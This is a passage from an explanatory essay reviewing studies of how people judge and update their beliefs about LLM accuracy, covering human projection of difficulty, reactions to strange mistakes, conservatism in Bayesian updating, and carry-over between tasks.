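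A fairer test compares models that learned the task in the same way, and in those comparisons the larger model scores higher. Llama-2 13B scores 0.79 against 0.76 for Llama-2 7B, and GPT-4 scores 0.64 against 0.54 for GPT-3.5. BERT's lead over the fine-tuned Llama-2 13B is 0.025, which could easily be chance, since the standard error of an AUC around 0.8 is about 0.02 with 492 test pairs. On the pairs where the first answer was right, Llama-2 13B was slightly ahead, at 0.87 against 0.86. BERT's score also came from averaging five separately trained copies, which usually helps. The test pairs came from the extremes of BERT's own ranking, which probably favoured it, though they must also include some of its most confident mistakes.

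Evidence from a related task points the same way. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models of many sizes to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. In a task on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, one family of models had an error of 0.54 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.50 at 14 billion, though the 8-billion version was also at 0.54. In some other experiments, size made almost no difference. Predicting choices is different from predicting beliefs about an LLM, but if making models larger destroyed information about how people think, the larger models should have done worse, and they mostly didn't.

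The survey shows that a small model trained on enough examples can predict these generalisations about as well as a model a hundred times its size. It is still unclear whether a large recent model would do better with the same training.

### What one survey can't cover

Because each respondent saw only one answer, the survey can't show whether one serious failure affects a user's later judgement more than many competent answers. The questions came from tests and were mostly multiple-choice, so the data don't cover tasks such as writing an email to a client, where a reply can be good in one respect and poor in another.

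Pooling everyone's responses can also mislead. If half the population thinks a model that can do chemistry can also do biology, and the other half doesn't, a pooled estimate describes neither half. Taking the majority response hides the same disagreement in the test set, where a pair that led five out of eight people to change their beliefs counts the same as one that led all eight to do so.

The most serious limit may be the age of the data. Vafa and colleagues presented the results in July 2024, so all the responses were collected before then, when many respondents may have had little experience with LLMs. The researchers recommended collecting new examples over time. MIT reported that they planned to study how people's beliefs about LLMs change with use, and that they hoped others would use the dataset as a benchmark.

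A non-exhaustive search up to October 2026 found no repeat of the question-pair survey. The nearest later dataset comes from an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, with 7,200 trials. Participants received repeated feedback on one scripted AI with a fixed accuracy in each task, but the experiment did not ask them to generalise from one particular question to another. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), subjects predicted the choices that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, would make on a person's behalf. The experimenters compared these predictions with the model's real choices and with people's own, and found that on average the predictions were closer to people's choices. The study measured what people expect of an AI, but not how seeing one answer changes that expectation.

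## What do people infer from a right answer and from a wrong one?

People change their minds about an LLM more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Vafa and colleagues estimated the difference with BERT, the small language model they had trained on their survey responses. For each of 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted the chance that seeing the LLM's answer to one question would change a person's belief about how the LLM would do on the other. The average chance was 46% if the answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. These figures are predictions, but the survey responses have the same pattern.

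### Is the difference a bias?

Someone who expects a right answer should change her belief more after a wrong one, as the tax example showed. But the 46% and the 32% measure how often beliefs change, not by how much, and for a perfectly consistent reasoner the two frequencies would be equal. Her possible changes, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average to zero. So for any pair of questions, if a right answer would not change her belief, a wrong answer should not change it either, and vice versa.

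However, rounding hides small changes of belief, and this alone can create a gap between the reported effects of right and wrong answers. If a respondent gives the model an 80% chance of getting the first question right, a wrong answer must move her belief about the other question four times as far as a right one would, say 8 points down rather than 2 up. If she rounds to the nearest five, she will report only the fall. The top of the scale has a similar effect, because a respondent who already says 100% can't report a higher number.

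So the gap doesn't prove that people over-react to errors, though they may well do so. To find out, a researcher would need to know what chance each respondent had given the observed answer of being right, but the survey asked only about the other question.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

How much an answer changes people's beliefs also depends on the question. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, an LLM answers a basic question about colour, and people then judge how likely it is to answer a complex chemistry question correctly. A right answer about colour is unlikely to change their belief, but a wrong one is more likely to. One survey respondent gave this reason: "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Vafa and colleagues warn that these interpretations don't hold for every pair of questions.

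In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) offer a theory of this pattern. They assume that people judge performance with an *ability model*, a more general form of the Rasch model from test theory. In this model, the chance of success depends on a single ability and the difficulty of the task, and success on a hard task or failure on an easy one reveals the most about that ability.

Suppose a person or an AI is either strong or weak, and an observer thinks strong and weak are equally likely.

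| | Chance of success at an easy task | Chance of success at a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 95% | 60% |
| Weak agent | 70% | 20% |

A strong agent is three times as likely as a weak one to succeed at the hard task, but only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at the easy one. If the observer sees a success at the hard task, the odds that the agent is strong go from even to three to one, or 75%. Failures work the other way round. A weak agent is six times as likely as a strong one to fail the easy task (30% against 5%) and only twice as likely to fail the hard one (80% against 40%). (The inequality that Dreyfuss and Raux print for failures seems to be reversed, but their predictions agree with this example.)

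| What the observer sees | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success at another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Success at a hard task | 75% | 50% |
| Success at an easy task | 58% | 43% |
| Failure at a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Failure at an easy task | 14% | 26% |

Whether a failure changes the observer's expectation more than a success therefore depends on the task. With the easy task, a failure lowers the expectation by 14 points and a success raises it by 3. With the hard task, a failure lowers it by 7 points and a success raises it by 10. A user who tests a model on tasks any child could do will learn little unless it makes a mistake.

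The theory applies within a domain, such as mathematics, where it is plausible to simplify by assuming a single ability. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this also explains why, for most of the random pairs of questions in Vafa and colleagues' survey, seeing the answer to one question didn't change people's beliefs about the other. People probably think that ability in mathematics goes with ability in physics but not with ability in literature.

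### Judging an AI by human difficulty

The observer in the example knows which tasks are easy and which are hard. A user judging an LLM usually has to guess, and Dreyfuss and Raux propose that her guess leans on what she knows about people:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

They call this *human projection*, and λ measures its degree from 0 to 1. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 10 for people and 60 for the AI. A user with λ = 0 correctly rates its difficulty for the AI as 60. With λ = 1 she rates it as 10, and with λ = 0.5 as 35. If the AI gets the question wrong, a user with λ above 0 thinks the mistake is sillier than it was.

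Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from a user who has two pieces of information. She starts with a guess that the AI's difficulty is about the same as the human one, and then gets a noisy hint of what it really is. She combines them according to how reliable each one is, which gives

λ = variance of the hint ÷ (variance of the hint + variance of the starting guess)

If the variance of the hint is three times that of her starting guess, λ is 0.75. A user with almost no information about what LLMs find hard has a λ close to 1, which is a sensible use of the little she has. Better information should lower λ, but it doesn't follow that experience does so in practice.

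We can see what projection does to her conclusions by supposing that the strong and weak agents are AIs, and that a question's difficulty for an AI is unrelated to its difficulty for people. Half of the human-easy questions are AI-easy and half are AI-hard, and the same is true of the human-hard questions. A strong AI then gets 77.5% of either kind right and a weak one gets 45%, so the human difficulty of a question should make no difference to what she infers from the answer.

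| What the user sees | Chance that the AI is strong, if she projects fully | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a human-hard question | 75% | 63% |
| Right answer to a human-easy question | 58% | 63% |
| Wrong answer to a human-hard question | 33% | 29% |
| Wrong answer to a human-easy question | 14% | 29% |

She makes her largest error after the AI gets a human-easy question wrong, when she gives it half the credit it deserves. But she is also too impressed when it gets a human-hard question right, so projection can make her trust the AI too much as well as too little.

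People can also project onto other people. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who makes basic grammar mistakes in a foreign language. Such mistakes might suggest that a native speaker is poorly educated, but they suggest very little about a foreigner, because grammar that is basic for a native speaker may be hard for someone who learned the language as an adult.

### A test with school mathematics

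To test the theory, a researcher needs to know how hard the same questions are for people and for an AI. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) note that earlier research had usually estimated these two difficulties separately, and they propose an experiment that would compare them under the same conditions. Dreyfuss and Raux measured both difficulties on the same set of mathematics questions.

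The study used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS (Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study), an international school test. The questions ranged from fourth grade, for children of about ten, to the end of high school. Adults recruited through Prolific answered them, with an average of about 41 adults per question. A question's human difficulty was the percentage of adults who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92 and averaged 30.

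The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the questions right. It failed roughly a fifth of them whether they were easy or hard for humans, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in its results. Dreyfuss and Raux describe its performance as uncorrelated with human difficulty, although their estimate leaves room for a weak link. They also say that an old model's results on one test are only an illustration and don't show how LLMs perform in general.

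They then asked 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other or heard any mention of human difficulty. Each participant tried to solve ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus.

| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
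|---|---|---|
| Average belief | 64% | 80% |
| Share of beliefs that were exactly 100% | 14% | 43% |
| Belief for the easiest questions, roughly | 85% | 90% |
| Belief for the hardest questions, roughly | 30% | 65% |
| Change in belief per extra point of human difficulty | −0.66 | −0.32 |

On average, participants expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, close to the true figure of 82%. But they expected too much of it on questions that people find easy and too little on questions that people find hard. If 50% more of the population got a question wrong, participants' belief that ChatGPT would get it right fell by about 16 points, though it should have fallen little or not at all.

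The slope for ChatGPT is about half the slope for people. Dreyfuss and Raux think this is at least partly because people believe machines are better at mathematics. Somebody who thinks an agent is very able expects it to do fairly well even on hard questions, which flattens the slope. The flatter slope therefore might not mean that participants projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT only halfway. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the participants who were predicting people's performance, and found a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. This group had only about 22 people, but the result is consistent with participants relying almost fully on human difficulty when they judged ChatGPT.

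The study's design may have encouraged participants to project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux had them solve each question before predicting how ChatGPT would do, to give them a sense of how hard the question was for a person. A user who asks a model for help with something she can't do herself gets no such reminder of human difficulty, and may rely on it less.

### What one answer changed

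The second part of the experiment tested what people infer from a single answer. Each participant estimated the chance of success on one of the ten questions that had seemed hardest in the initial test, saw the answer to a different question, and then estimated the same chance again. Dreyfuss and Raux randomly assigned each participant to see either a right or a wrong answer, to a question that was either very easy or very hard for people. The results cover 809 people judging ChatGPT and 231 judging a person.

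The results agreed with the theory in both groups. People raised their estimate more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one, and lowered it more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one. The table shows how much larger the rise was, or how much smaller the fall, when the observed question was ten points harder for humans.

| Ten extra points of human difficulty | Judging a person | Judging ChatGPT |
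|---|---|---|
| After a success, added to the rise | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| After a failure, taken off the fall | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |

The easy and hard successes were about 80 points of difficulty apart, so at this rate, seeing ChatGPT get a hard question right raised people's belief by about 13 points more than seeing it get an easy one right. The easy and hard failures were 68 points apart, and an easy failure lowered belief by about 5 points more than a hard one. If ChatGPT's performance had nothing to do with human difficulty, both differences should have been zero.

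The effect after successes is larger, but it is weaker evidence of projection. People were predicting performance only on hard questions, so a success on a hard question may have raised their belief partly because the two questions were similar, a possibility Dreyfuss and Raux raise. After a failure, similarity would have the opposite effect to projection, making a failure on a hard question lower people's belief more than a failure on an easy one. Yet failures on easy questions lowered it more. The 5-point difference after failures is therefore harder to explain without projection, although it is smaller. Repeating the experiment with easy questions to predict would help separate the effect of perceived ability from that of similarity.

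### Is projection a mistake?

Participants' beliefs about ChatGPT were wrong, but they could hardly have known that. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error or a bias. A typical user doesn't know how a model works or what its developers trained it on, so human performance is the best guide she has. Studying each kind of task separately would spare her the false assumptions, but she would need many more answers to learn anything useful, and might give up on a good model in the meantime. How much projection misleads her depends on how closely the AI's performance on her tasks follows how hard they are for people.

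Vafa and colleagues ran a small test with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, in which respondents knew that the answers came from AI systems or from people, but not which came from which. When the answers came from people, the success rate on the next question rose with respondents' confidence that it would be answered correctly. For LLMs the link was much less clear. This suggests that the same way of generalising from one answer to the next predicts people's performance better than LLMs', at least for two kinds of question and 15 human test-takers. It isn't evidence that respondents knowingly projected human traits onto machines, since they couldn't tell whose answer they were looking at.

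People project their own choices onto an LLM even when no answer is right or wrong. In the experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the 300 participants first faced the same decisions as GPT-4o, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predicted its choices. They expected it to choose as they had, and more generous participants tended to predict more generous choices. Everyone was predicting the same average choice in each problem, so these differences came from the participants.

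In a follow-up, 300 other participants predicted what people would choose. Their own choices influenced their predictions about as strongly as in the GPT-4o experiment, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. Your own choices are a reasonable guide when you are predicting other people's. Participants who had used AI more were no better at predicting GPT-4o, and they did not project their own choices onto it noticeably less.

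### Mistakes that no person would make

In the mathematics experiment, answers were either right or wrong. Advice can be useless in different ways, some of which look much stranger than others. Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the pregnancy and parenting website ParentData.org, founded by the economist Emily Oster, to test whether the strangeness of a mistake matters.

Dewey chooses from prepared answers that the website's staff have checked. It scores how closely a parent's question matches each prepared question and shows the answer to the closest match, provided the score is high enough. Its typical mistake is therefore to give a good answer to a different question. For example, one parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car would be as useless to her as one about the best brand of baby food, but a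 person might make the first mistake and few would make the second.

Dreyfuss and Raux define the *reasonableness* of a wrong answer as how similar people think it is to the nearest useful one. It plays the same role here as human difficulty does in mathematics. A person who gives an unreasonable answer is probably not very competent. But Dewey measures similarity differently from people, and may score two texts as a close match when a parent would see them as far apart. A user who assumes that Dewey measures similarity as people do will take the baby-food answer as a sign of a bad chatbot.

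To build the test, the researchers read about 2,200 real conversations and picked out pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. Other parents estimated the chance that a reasonable human would have misunderstood in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the two answers were equally useless but one was clearly more reasonable.

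The participants were 905 people who had young children, were expecting one or were trying for one. Each read five real conversations. Dewey gave useful answers in the first three, which were the same for everyone, and made a mistake in each of the last two. For those two, 451 participants saw the more reasonable answer from each pair, and 454 saw the less reasonable one. After every conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey would answer a parenting question correctly and how much they trusted it. At the end, they chose between links to the chatbot and to a collection of parenting articles.

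| | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief that Dewey answers correctly | baseline | 80% larger |
| Fall in trust | baseline | 75% larger |
| Chose the link to the chatbot | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The ten-point difference in the choice of link would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.005). The difference in later use is less certain, because it comes from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other, and its p-value of 0.045 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But it is in the same direction as the other results, and it reflects what people did on their own after the study had ended.

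Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, and differed only in which of its mistakes the researchers had shown them, so its real accuracy can't explain their different beliefs. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, most of Dewey's answers are highly useful. The participants who saw the stranger mistakes were therefore turning away from a good service.

Strange mistakes may still be a sign of how accurate an AI is. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may have a cruder way of matching texts than one that never does, and might make more mistakes of every kind. Testing this would require comparing many chatbots to see whether the ones with stranger mistakes are also less accurate, and the experiment used only one. The participants also had no reason to know how Dewey picks its answers, so it was sensible for them to take the baby-food answer as a bad sign.

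Most LLMs compose a new reply instead of picking one from a stock, and people may react differently to their mistakes. A fluent reply that is wrong in one detail can look reasonable. If people forgive reasonable mistakes more easily, as they did with Dewey, they may forgive some that do more harm than an answer about baby food to a question about car seats, which is easy to recognise as irrelevant.

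### Algorithm aversion

Researchers studied how people react to machines' mistakes well before chatbots became common. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published a paper on *algorithm aversion* subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Avoiding an algorithm after a mistake is erroneous only if the algorithm would still have done better than whoever takes over from it.

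Later findings don't all agree. In 2020 Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti argued that people reject algorithms where outcomes are uncertain because of diminishing sensitivity to error. People mind the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one more than an equal difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. They may therefore prefer an erratic forecaster who is sometimes exactly right to an algorithm that is always a little off, even if the algorithm is closer on average. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had reported the opposite of aversion, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement that they called *algorithm appreciation*.

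Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help to explain the conflict, because the same person could trust an AI too much after seeing it solve a hard problem and too little after seeing it get an easy one wrong. Researchers who showed people different kinds of performance might then find appreciation in one study and aversion in another. This is plausible, but Dreyfuss and Raux didn't go back to the older experiments to check whether task difficulty accounts for the results.

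High expectations could also make users seem averse to machines even if they don't dislike them. With the average expectations from the mathematics experiment, a user who follows Bayes' rule would lower her expectations of ChatGPT after a wrong answer four times as much as she would raise them after a right one. For answers from a person, the ratio would be about 1.8. To show a real aversion, an experiment would have to start with participants who have equal expectations of the machine and the person, and then have both make the same mistake.

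## Does repeated use correct these beliefs?

In the mathematics experiment, people saw a single answer before they revised their estimates. Regular users see hundreds, which should give them a better idea of what the model can do. Experiments with repeated feedback suggest that users slowly learn how well the model does the task they are working on. They also apply some of what they learn to other tasks, where it may not hold.

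### Three tasks with one assistant

Biswas and colleagues tested both kinds of learning in their experiment with 240 people and a simulated AI. They gave each person ten questions in each of the three tasks and scripted the AI's answers to be 30% correct in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% in questions about pictures. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right and rated their confidence in doing the task themselves. They then answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it. Afterwards they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they hadn't used the AI, and estimated its chances again.

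People's beliefs from one task affected their expectations in the next, which is known as *carry-over*. If one person's last estimate in a task was 10 points higher than another's, her first estimate in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher.

Some of that link may arise because some people expect more of machines in general, regardless of what they have seen. Opening estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation. Someone with high expectations will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if she has learned nothing. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with herself, the link fell to 0.4 points per 10, which could easily be due to chance.

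However, that comparison probably understates carry-over. Someone who happens to start her second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to end it high too. If she then starts the third task with a normal estimate, the high ending appears to have led to a lower start. With only two changes of task per person, this pattern can hide real carry-over.

The order of the tasks is better evidence because it was random. Biswas and colleagues estimate that people who had just seen the AI get nine out of ten right started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get three out of ten. So experience carries over, but the effect is small for such a large difference in performance.

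People also acted on their beliefs. At the same level of self-confidence, a rise in someone's belief in the AI from 50% to 80% multiplied the odds that they would let it answer by about 1.8. An equal rise in self-confidence divided those odds by about 1.6. Biswas and colleagues call beliefs about the AI the dominant driver of reliance, but the difference between the two effects is small enough that it could be due to chance.

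### How fast should a belief move?

To judge how fast people learned, Biswas and colleagues used the *Beta-Binomial model*, which applies Bayes' rule to a series of right and wrong answers. It treats a person's opening belief as if it came from a number of imaginary earlier answers, S. Real answers are then added to the imaginary ones:

posterior belief = (S × prior belief + right answers seen) ÷ (S + all answers seen)

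Suppose a user starts out believing that an LLM answers 70% of questions correctly, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. The table shows what she should believe after seeing some real answers, and what she would believe if she changed her estimate by only half as much as she should.

| Real answers seen | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief at half the rate |
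|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One right | 73% | 71% |
| One wrong | 64% | 67% |
| Three right and seven wrong | 50% | 60% |

The last row shows what participants saw in the grammar task, where the AI's true accuracy was 30%. After ten questions, even a perfectly consistent reasoner would overestimate the AI's accuracy by 20 points, because her earlier opinion counts for as much as the new evidence. If she updated at half that rate, she would overestimate it by 30 points.

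To work out S, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. In the model, the gap between those two numbers is 1 ÷ (S + 1). The user in the table would say 73% and 64%, a gap of about 9 points, which gives an S of 10. If the gap were 25 points, S would be 3, and she should change her mind much faster.

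People updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own forecasts implied. The estimate was 52% for participants whose forecasts passed the strictest checks and 47% to 49% under looser rules. Psychologists call this *conservatism*, and Ward Edwards was writing about it in 1968.

The estimated size of the shortfall is accurate only if S is. Somebody whose belief is firmer than the model assumes will seem to update too slowly even if she follows Bayes' rule exactly. If S were really 30, a right answer should raise a belief of 70% by only 1 point, not 3. Fewer than half of the sets of forecasts passed the strictest checks, and in some analyses Biswas and colleagues filled gaps with an assumed value of S. But assumed values of 5, 10 and 20 all gave a rate of about half, so the result doesn't depend on which of these is used.

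Slow learning may explain why the order of the tasks had such a small effect. If the user in the table updated her estimate at half the rate, she would end at 75% after seeing nine right answers out of ten, and at 60% after seeing three. The AI's accuracy differs by 60 points between the two cases, but her final estimates differ by only 15. If about a third of that difference carries over, her opening estimates for the next task would differ by about 5 points.

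The same data help show whether people over-react to errors, which the survey of question pairs left open. *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, adjusts for how surprising each answer was, using participants' earlier estimates of the AI's chances. With that adjustment, the odds that a person changed her estimate were still about 12% lower after a right answer than after a wrong one. People may be slightly more sensitive to errors than surprise alone would explain, but a difference that small could also arise because people rounded their estimates or were already too near the top of the scale to raise them.

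### When does an unchanged estimate show inertia?

On average, estimates in this experiment moved 49% as far as Bayes' rule required after an answer, but about two-thirds did not change. When Biswas and colleagues excluded the unchanged estimates, the rate rose to 95%. This suggests that the average was low mainly because some people left their estimates unchanged, rather than because everyone moved about half as far as they should.

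Biswas and colleagues offer the 95% as a description of the reports, not as a measure of how fast people learn. It doesn't show that people learn at the right speed whenever they learn at all, because they may round their estimates. Suppose a user should raise her estimate by 1 point after each of five right answers, but reports only in steps of five. She might give the same number four times and then raise it by 5. Over the five answers, she has moved exactly as far as she should, but someone who looked only at the estimate that changed would conclude that she had moved five times too far.

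A single unchanged estimate is therefore weak evidence of inertia. A long run of them is better evidence, because small changes add up to one too large for rounding to hide. The estimate of the user in the table should fall from 70% to 50% over ten grammar questions, so even if she rounds to the nearest ten, she should eventually report a lower number. If she still says 70% at the end, she held her opinion much more firmly than assumed in the model, isn't learning, or has stopped bothering to move the slider.

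Many participants produced sequences like this. Biswas and colleagues compared several explanations for each person's ten estimates in a task, and "no change" fitted best in 233 of the 656 sequences they could classify. For 42 of the 240 people, it fitted best in all three tasks. These labels are rough, since ten estimates are limited evidence of how somebody thinks. When the researchers simulated people who never updated, their method identified only 60% of them correctly.

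Some people gave the same estimate throughout each task, although they had seen at least as much evidence against their beliefs as other people had. Their estimates stayed about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. Everyone else started about equally far off and finished 21 points away, so seeing ten answers per task reduced their error by roughly a third. AI literacy, trust in automation and self-confidence did not reliably predict whose estimates the researchers classified as "no change".

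### Should a user start afresh with each task?

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would reset her beliefs about the AI when she changes task, and they treat carry-over as irrational. Resetting is rational only if she is sure that the AI's accuracy in one task has no bearing on its accuracy in the other. She has good reason to doubt that, because the same system does both tasks and, if it was badly made, may be bad at both.

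How much she should carry over depends on how strongly she thinks the two accuracies are correlated across AI systems. Suppose she thinks that systems average 65% in both tasks and vary by the same amount in each, with a correlation of r. If the relationship is a straight line, then before she sees any answers in the new task she should expect

accuracy in the new task = 65% + r × (posterior belief in the old task − 65%)

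Suppose grammar has gone badly and her belief there has fallen to 45%. She should still expect 65% for travel if r is 0, but 59% if r is 0.3 and 49% if r is 0.8.

On these assumptions, a person who puts the correlation at 0.3 should start the next task 3 points higher for every 10 points of posterior belief. This is about what Biswas and colleagues found, so we can't tell from their data whether users are reasoning well or sticking to the last number they gave. To show a mistake, they would need to compare the carry-over with how strongly abilities correlate across real systems, which they can't measure with a single scripted AI.

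Carry-over made participants' estimates worse in this experiment, but only because of its design. Each participant did one task at each of three AI accuracies (30%, 60% and 90%). Someone who began with the 30% task had only better ones ahead, and someone who began with the 90% task had only worse ones, so a bad start was a sign that the AI would do better later. Participants couldn't have known this, and a real assistant is unlikely to work that way.

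Carry-over is harder to justify when the next task involves a different system. Biswas and colleagues cite *One Bad Apple* (2024), in which Benjamin Richardson, Panda Kumar Sachin and Aaron Schecter found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. The same formula could justify this, but r would then have to measure how strongly one developer's failure predicts another's.

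### Do people expect one general ability?

People who think of an AI as having a single general intelligence could generalise too much from its answers on one topic to its performance on others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a trivia quiz to test whether people hold this belief. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then learned both true scores.

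The people and the AI that participants judged had almost the same scores. Kelly and colleagues chose five strong and five weak players from an earlier round of the quiz. For each topic, they then picked a language model that did about as well as those players. The AI was thus a patchwork of several models, and any difference in how participants judged it came from what they thought it was, not from how well it did. These are the scores of the weak group and the AI matched to it:

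| Topic | Weak human players | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Art history | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| Video games | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| Cities | 33.8% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | 60.0% | 62.5% |

Participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who learned the scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the strong AI about 0.6 questions above the equally strong people.

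Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but their beliefs about its abilities in different topics were much more correlated than their beliefs about another person's. After the first round with the weak AI, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four topics. They had already underestimated it in video games and mathematics, so the feedback made their estimates in those two topics less accurate.

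Carry-over is harmful here, although expecting a high correlation between topics isn't unreasonable in itself. A participant who sees one AI's scores can learn what that AI is good at, but she would need to see many AIs to learn whether those that do well in art history usually do well in mathematics. The error is harder to excuse in the fourth round, because participants had by then seen the AI's scores on 36 questions in each topic, and their estimates for the four topics were still too close together.

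Kelly and colleagues also found that people learned little about their own ability. Participants outscored the weak players and the weak AI by about 3 questions out of 12, but even after 16 sets they predicted that they would score about the same as them. A user who underestimates herself in this way may give an AI work that she would do better herself.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

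Users can learn faster when they have one clear signal to follow. Some AI systems state how confident they are in their answers, and these figures are often too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people could learn to correct for this. The 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out if it was.

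There were equally many dots of each colour, so looking at them didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by working out how its stated confidence related to its accuracy. For an overconfident AI, the best rule was to believe it only when its stated confidence was above about 75%. For an underconfident one, the cut-off was about 25%. Li and Steyvers also included an AI that was more likely to be right when it claimed to be unsure.

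| How the AI stated its confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Backwards | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently too sure or not sure enough. Li and Steyvers described this learning with a formula that turns stated confidence into the participant's own belief:

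log-odds of belief = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%. The number b measures how much a participant trusts the AI regardless of its stated confidence, and w measures how much weight she gives that confidence. After each answer, both change by an amount that depends on how wrong her belief was. At the start, b was about 0.6, so participants read "50% confident" as about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and they read it as about 13%. This was much more accurate, because this AI was almost never right when it stated 50%.

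Many people didn't learn to use the backwards AI well. In the last 20 trials, 44% of those who worked with it were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, their average w was about zero. They had stopped taking high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but hadn't learned that it meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

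Li and Steyvers made learning easier than it usually is. There was only one task, and a participant who fully understood the AI's confidence could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Participants also found out straight away whether each answer was right. But the owner of the inbox may never hear from a client who received the wrong date, so she may not count that reply as an error.

She also gets evidence only about the work she gives the model. In Biswas and colleagues' study, people saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer for themselves, which rarely happens at work. If the owner wrongly thinks the model can handle billing disputes, she may learn of some of its bad replies. But if she wrongly thinks it can't, she won't give it any disputes and could go on believing this for years.

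### Why one answer changes so little elsewhere

Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs carry over from grammar to travel, whereas most single answers in Vafa and colleagues' survey of question pairs changed no belief about another question. These findings are compatible, partly because the survey showed each respondent one answer, while Biswas and colleagues showed ten before each change of task. Suppose the user who starts at 70% with an S of 10 moves at half the Bayesian rate and carries over three-tenths of any change.

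| What she sees in one task | Change in her belief about that task | Change in her belief about another task |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | +1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| One wrong answer | −3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Three right and seven wrong | −10 points | −3 points |

Hardly anyone would report a change of 0.4 points, so the survey would record no change. One person could easily round away a change of 3 points too, but it can show up in an average over 240 people.

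The researchers also asked for beliefs in different ways. A survey respondent had already given a number for the second question before she saw the model's answer to the first, so she could repeat it, whereas a participant who moved from grammar to travel had no earlier number for travel. The survey's belief changes also exclude a person's general optimism about AI, but the 3 to 4 points of carry-over still include some of it.

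The range of tasks also differed. The survey's random pairs mostly combined unrelated subjects. The later experiment's three tasks were also dissimilar, but one assistant did them all in a single session, and participants estimated how often it would be right rather than whether it could answer one particular question. This probably encouraged them to think about the assistant as a whole.

Regular use is more like the later experiment, except that the user sees far more answers. After several hundred replies to clients, the owner of the inbox may know quite accurately how often the model gets them right. If she assumes that its skill at one task predicts its skill at another, this will raise or lower her expectations when she asks it to draft a contract. She has to check some contracts to find out whether that assumption is true, because more emails won't help her test it.

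## Do LLM abilities go together as people expect?

Kelly and colleagues found with their trivia quiz that people expect an AI's abilities in different subjects to go closely together. This could mean two things. Models that do well on one kind of task may also do well on another, which is a correlation across models and is useful to know about when choosing one. Or a model that gets one question right may be more likely to get a related question right, which is a correlation within a model. The owner of the inbox needs to know about this second correlation because she already has a model and is deciding what to give it.

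Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose a researcher writes 100 pairs of questions, each with one question about a firm's tax and one about a contract that the same firm has signed. She gives all of them to three models and gets these (invented) scores:

| Model | Tax questions right | Contract questions right | Contract questions right when the paired tax answer is right | Contract questions right when the paired tax answer is wrong |
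|---|---|---|---|---|
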